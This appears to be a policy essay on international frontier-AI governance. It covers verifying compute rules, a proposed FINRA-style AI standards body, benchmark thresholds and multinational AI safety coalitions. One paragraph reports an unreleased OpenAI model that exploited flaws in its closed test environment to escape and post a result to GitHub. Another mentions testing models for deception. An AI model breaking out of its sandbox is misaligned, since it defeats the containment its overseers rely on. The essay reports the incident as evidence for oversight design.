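Inspection also depends on technology that is still under development. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centers and that algorithms may improve quickly. Even after five years, they expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

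Baker and colleagues describe six methods of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could use these with relatively little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they keep quiet. The other three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These could eventually provide stronger evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solve several open problems.

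Some of that research has since appeared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match the record. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that existing tools are probably good enough for commercial models. Confidential computing, for example, lets a company run an agreed test on private data and reveal only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have demonstrated a check of this kind. But confidential computing was not designed to withstand an attack by a great power, so Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets.

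Inspection tools are currently more advanced for the civilian systems that Trager and colleagues want to regulate than for the military systems they leave out. Reviewing a state's laws and regulators requires none of these tools, so states could start with reviews and add inspections later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any AI chips whose use nobody can adequately verify. Inspectors or another approved method would confirm that the chips stay off. Limits on research would need further checks. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ones, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready for use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect hidden data centers to become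 the hardest thing to detect as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

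## Which questions about standards and membership do the authors leave open?

Ho and colleagues leave open how an Advanced AI Governance Organization could write standards fast enough to keep up with AI, which systems the standards should cover, and which states should agree on them first. They briefly discuss each question and suggest a partial answer.

Demis Hassabis gives more definite answers in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. He proposes that the United States create a Standards Body for frontier AI along the lines of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Hassabis is the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, where three of the eleven authors worked in 2023,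 but the proposal is his own and does not mention their paper.

FINRA supervises firms in one country, while the FATF reviews governments. Like FINRA, the proposed Standards Body would oversee companies directly, by testing their models itself. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, it would take the place of a national regulator, whose work an international organization might later review.

The idea quickly gained support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". The Trump administration was already considering an independent regulator of this type, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

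### Keeping standards up to date

Ho and colleagues write that standard setting "tends to be a slow process", especially when many countries and interest groups take part, while progress in frontier AI is rapid and hard to predict. They suggest that the Organization work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures, but they don't name any. They also suggest that a small group of states could deal with urgent risks first, leaving a broader membership to build long-term consensus. But they conclude that if AI keeps progressing at the 2023 rate, it may be difficult to establish reliable standards at all.

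Hassabis suggests that a fast expert body might test models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace any that had become too easy. At first it would write the tests in consultation with AI developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

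At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Quarterly updates are much faster than anything the FATF does, partly because there is only one government to satisfy. If other countries based their own rules on these tests, they would have to negotiate every revision or accept each one automatically. Critics have already objected that Britain's automatic use of the FATF's grey list hands the decision to the FATF, and tests that changed four times a year would raise that objection more often.

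One way around this would be to separate the rule from the test. Governments could agree that developers must check every frontier model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and experts could revise the check as needed. This would fit Ho and colleagues' suggestion of a partnership with faster bodies. Governments would still have to agree on what result should block a release, which is a political as well as a technical decision.

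The move from voluntary to compulsory testing could also be slow. Hassabis says compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests work, but he doesn't say who would decide whether they work. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, told Kahn's readers that this worried him. He understood the practical case for starting with volunteers, but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

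### Deciding which systems to cover

While nuclear technology and aviation have a limited number of operators, Ho and colleagues point out that AI already had billions of users in 2023. They think the Organization should concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, but admit that it will be hard to separate these from the tools that anyone should be free to use. Which systems count as advanced also changes, because a model that was at the frontier a year ago is now outdated and widely available.

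Many proposals draw the line by the amount of computing used in training. Hassabis would draw it by ability, counting a model as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmark tests. The same rule would apply to models from any country, whether or not the developer lets people download them. Models below the line, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

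Benchmarks can identify a capable model that took little computing to train, which a computing threshold would miss. But a developer can measure a model's scores only once the model is at least partly trained, so a benchmark threshold, unlike a computing threshold, cannot trigger a risk assessment before training starts.

Updating the benchmarks creates another difficulty. Suppose the body first requires a review of any model that scores 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill. A year later the best models score 90, and the body raises the threshold to 80. A new model that scores 70 would not need a review, although it would have needed one a year earlier. If the body instead keeps the threshold at 60, this model will still need a review, but so will models from more developers every year, including some of the startups and universities that Hassabis wants to exempt.

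The choice depends on whether "frontier" means the best models of the day or models above a fixed level of danger. Hassabis does not settle this. Ho and colleagues define the Organization's main concern by global risk, which supports using a fixed level. Raising that level would make sense only when defenses had improved, for example if companies had fixed the software flaws that a model scoring 70 could find.

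A review before release can also miss what happens inside a company. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post a result on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while running in a closed test environment. The model spent an hour finding flaws in the environment, then used them to get out and post the result. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent this.

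### Which states should join first?

Although AI governance may need to cover every country, Ho and colleagues expect that aligned countries may form "governance clubs", small groups that agree on rules and may admit others later. A club can decide faster but may find it harder to enlist other countries afterwards. Ho and colleagues don't explain why, but one likely reason is that latecomers have had no say in the rules. Many countries that had to adopt FATF standards were in the same position.

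They leave the larger question open, writing that it is "unclear what institutional processes would satisfy the demands of legitimacy and effectiveness".

Hassabis would start with a single country and hopes its work would lead to shared international standards. He would rely mainly on access to the American market. Once the tests became compulsory, foreign developers who wanted American customers would have to pass them too. Kahn compares this to medicine, where many countries depend heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions.

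Restricting access to American customers would not influence every developer. As Kahn notes, a government that builds a model for its own military does not need those customers. A commercial developer could also do without them if it had enough customers elsewhere. Chinese companies could realistically be in that position. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equaled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. A club led by the United States might therefore face a rival, and some countries might choose between them or join both.

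Altman has proposed making international membership central from the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes his plan for a US-led forum, modeled on the IAEA, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. All three chief executives want the United States to lead.

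But the US government may not want to lead an international body. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### Objections to the FINRA model

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations nine days after the proposal, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice. They raise five problems that they think the designers should solve without delaying the project.

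The most familiar open question is how to keep an AI body independent of the industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings lost public trust. An AI body that depended on developers' money could lose trust in the same way. FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public members outnumber industry representatives, although the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that public members can have conflicts of interest too. This safeguard may not last, since Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. Hassabis wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the AI body's board, but does not say that they should outnumber industry representatives.

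FINRA's record gives some grounds for concern. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it used the label on none in the first year. Kahn cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, that found at least 13 brokerages deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has also said that its fines are too low.

An AI standards body would face a national security problem that FINRA has never had. Tests of frontier models could reveal abilities that a government wants to keep secret, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. The body could stop serving the public if intelligence agencies took too much control of it, but if it avoided testing for sensitive abilities, an adversary might discover them first.

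The next question is whether governments and the public would accept a standards body as legitimate. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. The public might not trust it if it tested for the dangers that companies and security agencies care about but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

The remaining objections concern the testing itself. Companies decide what outside testers may see for each release, and most of the people who can test frontier models work in the private sector. The science of testing is also unsettled. Benchmarks become too easy, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes after the test. Quarterly updates would help with easy benchmarks but not with the other two problems.

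To protect the body's independence, the Council on Foreign Relations article recommends separating three jobs: defining what counts as safe, building the testing equipment, and doing the evaluations. AI companies could help fund shared equipment, but only neutral money should fund the definitions. This seems a good answer to the conflict of interest, but it would not solve the problem of legitimacy abroad, because other governments would still have no vote. Secrecy would make that problem worse, since those governments would have to accept some results without seeing the evidence.

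### Two broader coalitions

Finland and Norway tried a wider membership. In September 2026 they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), backed by leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signers included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States and China were not among them, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026).

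Under the call, companies would accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. United Nations members would also explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of ability. This institution resembles the Advanced AI Governance Organization. But the call sets no thresholds or timetable, so whoever builds the institution would have to settle the questions of speed and scope.

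The Paris Call, which France hosted on 9 November 2026, also included companies. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

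The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", so this commitment applies earlier than the review Hassabis proposes. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc reports that there are no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

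The Paris Call admits companies, so three of the largest American AI firms joined even though their government did not. This partly gets around the membership problem, but the firms are free to leave. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so that would be an early test of whether a club can recruit countries that were not among its first members.

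### New institutions or existing ones?

Ho and colleagues also leave open whether their institutions should be new or grow out of existing organizations, and whether the functions should be grouped differently. Governments have not settled the first question either. The Finnish and Norwegian call asks United Nations members to build on existing mechanisms and also to explore a new institution. The Paris Call relies more on existing arrangements, including an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

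On the second question, the Council on Foreign Relations article gives a reason to divide the work differently. Ho and colleagues give the Organization several jobs because the jobs support each other, but if the same companies pay for all of them, a conflict of interest in one can spread to the rest. An international organization could reduce that risk if governments paid for the standards and companies contributed only to the testing equipment. It would then depend on governments that might disagree about what the standards should be.
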